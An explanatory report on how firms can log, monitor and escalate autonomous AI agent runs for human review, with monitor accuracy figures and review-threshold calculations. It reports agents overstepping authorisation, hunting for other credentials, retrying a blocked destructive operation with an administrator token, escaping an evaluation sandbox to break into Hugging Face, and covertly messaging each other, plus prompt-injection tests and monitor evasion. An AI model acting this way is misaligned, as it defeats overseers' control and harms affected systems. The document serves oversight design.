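# Human Review and Escalation for Autonomous AI Agents, and What to Do When Their Logs Are Incomplete

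## Agent runs, their records and the people who review them

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, which let it take actions as well as write text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Organisations use agents to develop software, configure systems, manage calendars and handle correspondence, often with nobody watching the agents work.

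A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the last action. An organisation that starts thousands of runs a week cannot have staff read them all. It needs software that picks out the runs a person should see, people with the power to stop or reverse what an agent does, and a way to escalate, or pass a run or an alert to someone with more authority or expertise. All of these depend on records, which come from several systems. The records differ in what they capture and in who could have changed them.

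The software around the model is called the harness. It feeds the model context, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes an agent as a model operating inside a harness, which determines what the model can reach, how it may act and how others can observe it. The harness also limits the number of steps, the cost and the running time. An agent pipeline is the larger system that starts runs, gives agents their tools, passes work between them and collects the results.

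### One run, step by step

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a case small enough to follow in full. A firm's document agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents to people outside the firm. Zhao wrote the records as a teaching example without running an agent.

**Instruction.** A run begins when a user sends a message, a scheduled job starts or another program makes a call. The harness then combines the instruction with the session history, any stored memories and the descriptions of the available tools into a list of messages for the model. Pirch and colleagues trace this sequence. The harness holds the full list, while the chat service or ticket queue that the request came from normally has a copy of only the request. A reviewer who has only the request is therefore missing most of what the model read.

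**Model output.** The harness sends the list to the model, which in many firms runs on a provider's servers. The model returns text that may include reasoning, a request to use a particular tool with particular arguments, or both. The harness adds this output to its list, and the provider can keep its own log of the exchange. A tool call at this stage is only text, so it has not yet changed any outside system.

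When the model writes a tool call, the harness parses the text, checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool and adds an entry to the action log, the record of what the agent did. The entry for one email in Zhao's case, tx-19, gives the agent's version, the user it acts for, the tool, the recipient, the permission it relies on and the time, 10:02:14. It also holds a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Three seconds earlier, the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, had logged a user's approval for that file and recipient. When a tool runs a command on a computer, the operating system can record which processes start and which files they open, if an administrator has turned on such auditing.

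**Effect in the world.** The firm's mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed its own hash of the attachment, which matched. The recipient's mail server would also have recorded the email's arrival.

The tool returns a result, which the harness appends to the list for the model to read before the next step. The result describes the effect of the call and can be wrong. For example, a mail tool may return a success message for an email that bounces an hour later. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches a limit, and the harness then sends the user a final reply. The full message stream typically contains the tool calls, their results and the intermediate reasoning, but Pirch and colleagues point out that the user may see only part of it, depending on the channel and its settings. They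 also warn that the intermediate messages can contain sensitive data, so a firm has to both keep its logs and control who reads them.

### What each record can show

| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Usually the harness | Tool calls, arguments, results and times, in order | Anything done outside the harness's own path |
| Reasoning log | The model produces the text; the harness or the provider stores it | What the model wrote about its goal, its options and its next steps | Whether the agent did what the text describes |
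| Provider's request log | The model provider | What went into the model and what came out | Whether the harness carried out the tool call |
| Operating system log | The machine on which the tool runs | Processes, file access, network connections | Which instruction led to them |
| Gateway log | A network or mail gateway | Traffic that left by that route | Traffic by other routes; the sender, if several share an account |
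| Outside service's record | The bank, code host or mail server | The effect that reached the service | The reason for it; the firm may also have no right to see it |

The reasoning log, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model produced while working out what to do. Harnesses often keep it in the same stream as the action log, so a reader can easily mistake the whole stream for a single account of events. It is better to treat the two logs as separate records. Suppose an agent's reasoning includes a plan to back up a database table and then delete it, but the action log contains a delete command and no backup. The reasoning log is then good evidence that the agent planned a backup, but not that one exists.

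An agent's actions can differ from its plan because of how the loop works. After the model produces its text, the harness has to parse it, permit the call and run the tool, and the outcome can change at any of those steps. The basic loop also has no step that compares the text with what happened. In the algorithm that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness appends the model's output to the list, looks in it for a tool call and acts on that call. Anything else in the output goes into the record unchecked. They similarly observe that the same skill, a set of written instructions for performing a kind of task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

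A reasoning log can still give a reviewer leads, though the reviewer needs another record to confirm them. A reviewer who finds a deleted file wants to know whether the agent deleted it because of the user's request, a misread document or a hostile instruction planted in a web page. The reasoning may mention the planted instruction, and the reviewer can then look for that page in the tool results. Before the agent acts, its reasoning may also be the earliest sign of what it will do.

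Action logs can also miss activity, and they may be poorly protected. If an agent uses one shell command to start a script that makes a hundred network requests, the action log may hold a single entry, and only the operating system or a gateway would record the requests. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the software enforced file access at the same privilege level at which it processed incoming data. They count this as a failure to separate privileges, and a log file protected by the same controls would presumably have the same weakness.

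This is why a firm would want an independent record, one written by a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls. The mail gateway provides one in the case of tx-19. Comparing an action log with such a record also tests whether the log is complete. As Zhao notes, an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. A firm gets one only if it routes the actions it cares about through a component that the agent does not control and has that component log them.

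### Review before an action, during a run and after it

A hypothetical firm's agents complete 10,000 runs a week, of which 20, or one in 500, contain an action the firm would want stopped. At ten minutes per run, reviewing them all would take about 1,670 hours a week, which is more than 40 full-time jobs. Reviewing 100 runs picked at random would take less than 17 hours, but would find a run with such an action only about once every five weeks. The firm therefore has to choose which runs a person reviews and when.

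Review before an action puts the agent on hold, so it can take no further consequential action until a reviewer reads the proposed tool call and approves or refuses it. This gives the most protection, since a refused payment never leaves the account. It also delays every action reviewed this way, perhaps by seconds if someone is at the screen and by a whole night if nobody is.

The volume of requests is the other difficulty. If each run at the invented firm included two actions that needed approval, reviewers would face 20,000 requests a week. If each harmful run contained one bad action, about one in a thousand of those requests would deserve a refusal. Reviewers may then start to approve out of habit, a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. Zhao suggests that a person could instead approve a defined batch once, such as several named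 documents for one recipient.

An approval also has to cover the action the agent then takes. In tx-23, another email from Zhao's case, the agent sent an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat interface, but the authorization server held no permission for that file and recipient. The confirmation shows only that the interface logged an event under a user's account. No record in the case can establish whether the user understood what the agent was about to send outside the firm.

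In review during a run, the agent works until a trigger halts it. A trigger is a condition that sends the run to a human reviewer. Zhou and colleagues give as examples actions that involve sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold. A monitor, which is a rule or model that reads the run's records and scores its risk, can supply other triggers. Most runs are not delayed. The protection depends on when the check takes place. Harnesses often let operators attach a check to an event such as a tool call or a file write. If the check comes before the harness executes the call, the suspicious action waits for the reviewer. If the check reads the log a minute later, the reviewer can stop only later actions and can't retrieve, for example, a customer list the agent has already sent to an outside address.

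Review after a run does not delay the agent, but it cannot prevent anything in that run. It lets the firm correct problems by restoring a file, warning a customer, or withdrawing a permission before the next run starts. It also gives the reviewer the most to read. Zhao distinguishes the configuration that exists before a run, the steps recorded so far during it, and the record of the finished run. Only a record of the run can show what the agent did, since the configuration can show only what it could do. A reviewer who looks the next day may also have the gateway's log and the outside service's record, while someone who approves an action in advance must decide without knowing its result.

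The design of the workspace can shift the boundary between these times. Zhou and colleagues describe a form of later review in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the system commits them. For example, a coding agent can work on an isolated copy of the files. The reviewer sees the finished edits before they change the real product, so the firm gets the protection of advance approval with one decision per run. This is harder to arrange for emails and payments, where there is often no copy to work on. Zhou and colleagues also treat autonomy as a setting that an operator can vary by task and by tool. The invented firm could require approval for payments, rely on triggers for most other work and read a sample of finished runs.

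### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these choices mandatory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that such a system allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the copy of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if they have reason to consider that the system may present a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's design must enable those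 people to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the wording of these four articles but postponed their application to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The four articles do not apply directly to machinery and the other products in Section B of Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it, so software that may fall outside these rules when it emails meeting notes falls within them when it is set to rank job applicants.

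Complying with the logging rule would not by itself tell a firm which records it needs. Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who or what should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised. On that view, the record of a run should also include what the reviewer had on screen, what they decided and how long they took. Without these details, an "approved" entry would not show whether the reviewer studied the material for ten minutes or simply clicked a button.

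## Signals that send a run to a human reviewer

A trigger sends a run to a human reviewer based on a signal, which is something software can read or compute from the run's records. The six main kinds of signal are the properties of an action, a monitor's score, the agent's own request for help, an alert from a security tool, a pattern across several steps or runs, and the state of the record itself. They rely on different records and miss different harms. Two numbers describe how well a set of triggers works. The miss rate is the share of harmful runs that no trigger catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that a trigger sends to review.

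### Properties of the action

Before the harness runs a tool call, software can check the tool and its arguments against a list of conditions and pause the agent if any apply. Typical conditions are that the action is irreversible, has an effect outside the firm, uses or grants high privileges, spends more than a set sum, or touches sensitive data such as passwords and customer records. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, takes medium-risk ones while an operator stays informed, and waits for approval before the rest. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway, before the agent can act. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) similarly places human checkpoints in a specification that separate software enforces,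 so that the limits do not depend on the agent's self-restraint.

A lookup of this kind is fast and gives the same answer every time. It works well when the danger is visible in the call, as with a payment of €50,000, but judging a call often requires more context. For example, a code upload that would be routine to a private repository is a leak if the repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checking the destination before the company's coding agent, Claude Code, uploads anything, and checking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

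Shell commands are the hardest case, because the text of a command may not show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the workspace. In one workspace it removes only files that the build can recreate, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A check that reads only the command can't distinguish between the two cases.

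Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. It records the files that changed, the protected files that the command read and any attempted connections. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request, and the software either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool would delete or overwrite a protected file, each paired with a safe twin that differed only in the tool's code. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, while the same approving model without the report blocked 61.8%. Wu and colleagues designed both the tool and this benchmark, and neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to the tool. The method covers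 only effects that the isolation can contain.

Staff can weaken fixed rules by writing broad exceptions to them. Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a whole programming language, which is nearly as permissive. A firm that relies on rules therefore has to review the exceptions too.

### Scores from a monitor

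No list can name every harmful action, so developers also have a model judge actions one by one. The model reads some part of the run's records and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor, which decides in place of the user whether an action may proceed. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked. For most other actions, the monitor first gives a quick verdict. At this stage it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the monitor examines the same material again and reasons before deciding.

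This monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent's justifications can't sway the monitor, and removes tool results because hostile instructions usually appear in them. In its tests, including this material made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user did not authorise. But without this material, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or invented it.

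OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor that reviews requests to act outside its sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitor, a separate agent that approves or refuses each request. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The monitor approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The monitor does not receive actions that stay inside the sandbox. Under the settings documented in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it also receives nothing if an administrator has set approvals to "never".

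Both monitors have to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether it is authorised, and they often misjudge authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrail models can tell an authorised operation from the same operation without authorisation. On 24 pairs of cases, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 pairs, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model.

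A monitor that defers to the user also offers less protection when the user's instruction is the problem. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction to make the call was in the user's message. A firm may want a second person to review some actions no matter who requested them, for example because someone may have taken over the user's account.

A monitor can also read the reasoning log, which may reveal a harmful plan while each action still looks ordinary. Anthropic regards such monitoring as complementary to its own check on actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review is no defence against a model that strategically hides its intent, and they name reasoning monitors among the additional methods needed. How useful a reasoning monitor is depends on monitorability, the extent to which a reader can predict or explain a model's actions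 from its reasoning text. Monitorability can differ between models, so a firm should retest the monitor whenever it changes the model. A firm should also never dismiss an alarm from another signal because the reasoning looks harmless, since the text may leave out what led to the action.

### How accurate the monitors are

Most published figures come from the developers, whose tests count the single harmful actions that the monitor allowed and the single harmless ones that it blocked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an early independent test of auto mode. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers wrote 128 requests for tasks such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky it was.

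| Monitor and test cases | Reported by | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 real tool calls | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not given |
| Auto mode: 253 actions, many from ambiguous requests | BestHub, on the independent test | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto mode: 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% | Not given |
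| Auto-review: synthetic overeager actions, and real requests that users had approved | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto-review: synthetic hostile instructions | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% | Not given |

The gap between 17% and 81% comes largely from what the two tests covered. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. The independent test concentrated on ambiguous requests. It also counted actions that auto mode never sends to its monitor, which made up 36.8% of the total. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were of this kind. The monitor still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that did reach it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also cites the 81% and 36.8% figures.

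Neither rate is a reliable estimate of the miss rate a firm would see. A Claude model labelled the actions in the independent test, with some human checking, and Anthropic has since changed the monitor. Anthropic's own figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so from sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode independently, but with a substitute model as the classifier. Of their tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% still ended in harm. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, the share was 14.8%, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. These results suggest a monitor that reads only text adds modest protection when the harm is in the code a command calls.

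People may catch fewer dangerous actions than the monitor. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. They also saw a stream of mostly harmless prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained reviewer would do with a few selected runs and the relevant records attached.

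Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the sessions.

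Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that plant hostile instructions in web pages or files. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Much of the difference probably comes from the models, because attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode. Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation. Separately, Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the monitor missed 12% of these attacks before it was strengthened and 7% afterward, and that the improvement included attacks the monitor had not been shown.

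OpenAI calculated its 0.9% rate for harmless requests by treating a request as harmless if a user approved it. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the refusals that count against the monitor may have been correct.

In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation ran without auto-review and other production safeguards. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim is hard to test, and it is self-reported and retrospective. Investigators who look back already know which runs to examine, while a live monitor has to pick them out from all the others, and staff then have to act on the result.

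Error rates for single actions can also understate how many runs are affected. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and checks 50 actions in each run, about 18% of harmless runs will include at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal of some kind. Sending every session with a refusal to a person would create far more work than one would expect from the 0.4% rate.

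### The agent's own requests for help

An agent can stop to ask a person a question, or it can report that it is unsure. When it asks a question, the harness can send the run to a reviewer. When it reports uncertainty, the harness can prompt the model for the probability that its plan is right and send the run to a reviewer if that probability is below a cut-off. The firm should first check these probabilities against past runs, because plans that a model rates as 90% likely to be right may be right far less often.

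An agent can send its own run to a reviewer by asking a question. This signal requires few resources and can reveal information that no outside monitor has. For example, the agent may have found two customers with the same name and be unable to tell which one the user meant. If it asks before it acts, the reviewer can still decide what it should do.

An agent's own requests for help are a limited signal because it asks only about problems it recognises. Wu and colleagues gave two agents 682 tasks in which following the request would cause harm, with no approval system in place. One agent declined or paused for input before any harm in 9.1% of tasks and caused harm in 19.7%. The other declined or paused in 1.0% and caused harm in 52.7%. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents under written rules and found that Claude Code asked a person in 11 of 180 steps.

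Overeager agents may treat an obstacle as a problem to solve themselves. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials instead of asking permission. Software that scores runs should therefore give no weight to an agent's silence, and any question an agent asks should go to someone who can answer it.

### Alerts from network, identity and host security tools

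A firm's existing security tools can also produce triggers. Network tools monitor traffic for unusual destinations, large transfers or port sweeps, in which a program tries many ports on other machines to find which services respond. Identity tools check login and permission records and can flag a credential in an unexpected place or a new administrator account. Host tools monitor the machine for unfamiliar processes, changes to protected files and attempts to gain full control.

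These tools usually run outside the agent's harness, so they can detect activity that the action log omits. They also look for the effects of the agent's actions, regardless of how it explains them. OpenAI received an alert about a port sweep in its research environment on 27 June, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, and its staff linked the activity to the evaluation.

The main difficulty is tracing an alert to a run. A network alert may show the machine and address but not the run or task. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads used the same credential for a software package store, so the credential did not show which agent was using it. Giving each run its own short-lived credential would let a firm match alerts to runs.

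Security tools also don't have the user's request, so they may flag a port sweep that is part of an authorised security test and miss an email to the wrong customer, which looks like normal traffic. Some alerts arrive late. Agents had gained administrator access to the package store by 26 June, but the alert that led staff to discover this came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the service unavailable.

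### Patterns across steps and runs

Some harms involve no single suspicious step. To find them, software has to join records that share an agent, user, credential or destination, then count events or look for links.

Repeated refusals are the easiest pattern to compute. Auto mode hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If a script started the run and nobody is there to ask, auto mode ends the run instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scripted runs start in manual mode by default, so a firm has to turn on auto mode for them. Codex also stops after repeated refusals.

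Three refusals in a row should send a run to a human reviewer, who can stop the agent or correct the rule that blocked it. Three wrong refusals in a row would be very unlikely if such errors were rare and independent, but an agent often retries nearly the same action, so one mistaken rule can cause all three. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a gate that refused one agent's attempt at a destructive operation seven times. The agent disclosed in its final message that the gate had blocked it with every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. One refusal could have been a simple mistake, but the series showed that the agent kept looking for a way through.

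Contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated is harder to detect. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in the package store, asking for files and information. They had permission to use the store, so writing a single file there might not look alarming. The pattern became visible when runs read files that other runs had written. A search for shared files, directory names or destinations could find such contact if the firm stores the records of different runs together.

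A handoff between agents can make an unauthorised task look authorised, because the second agent's record shows the first agent's instruction as if a user had given it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's full action history before returning the result.

Cross-run patterns take time to form, so the first runs will be over before a count reaches its limit. Ordinary faults can also produce these patterns. For example, a broken mail server might cause hundreds of agents to fail and retry within the same hour.

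### The state of the record

All the preceding signals depend on readable records, but a logging gap can also be a signal. A logging gap is a part of a run for which an expected record is absent, cut short or unreadable. Software can find these gaps by comparing the records that a run should have produced with those that arrived. It can check that the log has a beginning and an end, that no entry numbers are missing, that each tool call has a result, and that every email in the gateway's log has an entry in the action log.

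Without such a check, a gap can make a dangerous run look safe, because a monitor that adds up suspicious actions gives a low total to a run with half its actions missing. The software should therefore distinguish actions that received a low score from actions that were not scored. In the independent test of auto mode, more than a third of the actions were not scored. Caper's reports address this problem by listing the number of events included and omitted, and Caper instructs its approving model not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety.

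An agent's attempt to change the record is a stronger signal than a missing entry. Auto mode's default rules block actions that disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. Logs can also differ, as in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, where the gate's log recorded the seven refused attempts but a second log did not.

Logging gaps have many harmless causes, including crashes and full disks, so this signal can produce many false alarms. The weight a gap deserves depends on what the agent could have done while its actions were not being recorded. The signal also fails if the firm has never defined which records it expects, or if every record passes through the same faulty component.

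### Combining the signals

One simple rule sends an action to a person if its probability of success is low, if it is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a limit. Written out, with *p* for the probability of success and *c* for the cost, the rule is:

escalate if *p* < *p*-min, or the action is irreversible, or *c* > *c*-max.

Suppose an agent proposes to make a folder of customer contracts public so that one client can open a file. The change is almost certain to work, so *p* is 0.99. It costs nothing, and the owner can reverse it with one click. The rule allows it, although strangers could copy the contracts before anyone restores the setting.

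The example shows two faults. The probability of success measures whether an action will work, so it can be high for an action nobody wanted. "Irreversible" also has to cover an action's effects, since reversing the setting does not recover the copies. Adding a condition for sensitive data that becomes available outside the firm would catch this action.

The "or" in the rule is worth keeping because it lets one severe condition trigger a review, which averaging can prevent. If one of six signals scores 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others score 0.05, the average is 0.20, lower than for a run with six unremarkable scores of 0.30. Long runs make the problem worse. If one step out of 200 scores 0.99 and the rest score 0.02, the average is about 0.025, almost the same as for a run with no bad step. Taking the highest score preserves the warning in both cases.

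A sensible design uses both fixed rules and a monitor's scores to choose which runs a person reviews. The rules always trigger a review for a short list of conditions, such as a payment above a limit, an attempt to disable logging or contact between isolated agents, even if the monitor gives the run a low score. The scores determine which of the remaining runs a person sees. A run without a valid score goes to a separate check instead of receiving a score of zero.

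Developers can also require two signals to agree, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The two stages of auto mode work this way. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the second stage added, those rates were 0.4% and 17%. OpenAI also accepted somewhat more misses in a model that reviews code, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. This may suit a coding assistant, but the right cut-off depends on the harm and on how much time reviewers have.

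Letting any signal trigger a review creates the opposite problem, which is too many false alarms. If six independent signals each raise a false alarm in 2% of harmless runs, about 11% of harmless runs will trigger at least one. At the hypothetical firm with 10,000 runs a week, that would mean about 1,140 unnecessary reviews and, at ten minutes each, 190 hours of work. The firm can automatically review every run flagged for a condition that is both severe and rare, but it has to choose which of the other flagged runs to review.

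## Setting thresholds when reviewer time is limited

A firm can choose among flagged runs by comparing what each review is likely to save with what it costs. The comparison uses four quantities: *p*, the probability that the run is harmful; *r*, the chance that the reviewer catches the harm if it is there; *L*, the loss that a catch avoids; and *c*, the cost of the review. (In the rule at the end of the previous section, *p* stood for the probability of success and *c* for the cost of the action.)

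### When a review is worth its cost

A review saves money only if the run is harmful and the reviewer notices. The chance of both is *p* × *r*, so the expected saving is *p* × *r* × *L*. The firm should review the run if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a review costs $20, an unstopped harmful run costs $10,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful runs they review. The threshold for review is then $20 / (0.8 × $10,000) = 0.25%, or one run in 400. At that level of risk, 400 reviews would cost $8,000 and include one harmful run on average. Reviewers would catch it 80% of the time, so the expected saving would also be $8,000.

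The threshold falls as the possible loss rises. For a loss of $1,000 it is 2.5%, and for a loss of $1 million it is 0.0025%, or one run in 40,000. No monitor is likely to estimate such a small probability reliably, which is a good reason to send the most damaging kinds of action to a person by a fixed rule, whatever the monitor's score.

The firm has to compare a monitor's scores with past outcomes before it can treat them as probabilities. If 500 earlier runs scored between 0.6 and 0.7 and 15 of them were harmful, *p* for that band is 3%. *L* includes only the loss that the review can still prevent, which is the full amount for a payment on hold but perhaps very little for one that has left the account. The review cost, *c*, should include the cost of wrong refusals. If reviewers stop 10% of harmless runs and each mistake costs $100, this adds about $10 to the cost of a review and raises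 the threshold from 0.25% to about 0.38%.

### One week at the hypothetical firm

The firm in the earlier examples completes 10,000 runs a week, of which 20 are harmful. An average run therefore has a *p* of 0.2%, slightly below the threshold. Reviewing every run would cost $200,000 a week and save about $160,000.

Now suppose the firm has a monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Each week it flags 18 harmful runs and about 200 harmless ones. Of these 218 runs, 8.3% are harmful, so an average review costs $20 and saves about $660. Only two of the other 9,782 runs are harmful, so an average review of those would save less than $2.

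Each flagged run takes about 15 minutes to review, compared with the earlier estimate of ten for an ordinary run, because the reviewer also opens the gateway's log and other independent records. The flagged runs therefore take about 54 hours a week. If the firm has only 30 hours, its reviewers can finish 120 runs a week, and the backlog grows by about 98. After four weeks, nearly 400 runs are waiting, which is more than three weeks of work. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, describes such a queue as unstable. Once demand reaches the reviewers' capacity, the expected wait grows without limit, so a firm can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists a failure of multi-agent systems in which oversight reaches capacity before people can intervene.

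The firm can rank the flagged runs by expected loss avoided per minute, which is *p* × *r* × *L* divided by the length of the review. With *r* at 80%, three invented runs compare as follows:

| Flagged run | *p* | *L* | Review time | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits customer records | 20% | $2,000 | 10 minutes | $320 | $32 |
| Emails a file outside the firm | 8% | $10,000 | 15 minutes | $640 | $43 |
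| Changes a production database | 5% | $50,000 | 40 minutes | $2,000 | $50 |

Ranking by probability alone would put these runs in the opposite order, and the database change might never reach a reviewer.

Ranking also changes the cost of a review when time is short, from the $20 in wages to the saving from whatever the reviewer would otherwise have read. If the last run to fit into the 30 hours saves $30 per minute of review, a 15-minute review costs $450, and the threshold for a $10,000 loss rises from 0.25% to 5.6%.

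*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form from a mathematical model of people checking AI-generated drafts. In the model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its risk exceeds the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the loss and the effectiveness of review. The cost of time includes the delay to every other task in the queue. In the paper's example, riskier drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then let through drafts they would previously have checked, even though more of the drafts are bad. The model has no data from real reviewers, but it suggests that a threshold that keeps rising may be a sign that the firm has too few reviewers, even if they are allocating their time sensibly.

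Raising the cut-off on the monitor's score also brings the work within 30 hours. Suppose the higher cut-off catches 75% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. Reviewers would then get about 115 runs, 15 of them harmful, and need 29 hours to read them. If they instead kept the old cut-off and read the first 120 flagged runs to arrive, they would see only about ten harmful ones.

How much the firm loses by raising the cut-off depends on how well the scores separate harmful runs from harmless ones. Overall accuracy doesn't always show this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm choosing between monitors should therefore compare how many reviews each would need to reach the same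 miss rate.

Slowing the agents down would also reduce the queue. To fit the original 218 flags into 30 hours, the firm would have to cut its runs from 10,000 to about 5,500 a week. Pausing low-value tasks or the agents that produce the most flags could harm the business less than slowing every agent.

Adding reviewers may be better than keeping the 30-hour limit. Compared with the stricter cut-off, reviewing all 218 runs would take about 26 more hours and cost about $2,100 more a week. Reviewers would catch 2.4 more harmful runs on average, which would save $24,000. If a harmful run cost only $500, the extra reviews would save $1,200, less than they cost.

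Even then, the firm would need more than 54 hours of reviewer time, because flagged runs arrive unevenly. In the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait is proportional to *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of reviewers' time in use. This factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95%. To keep them at 80%, the firm would need 68 hours. Waits also grow when reviews vary widely in length, since one difficult case delays everything behind it.

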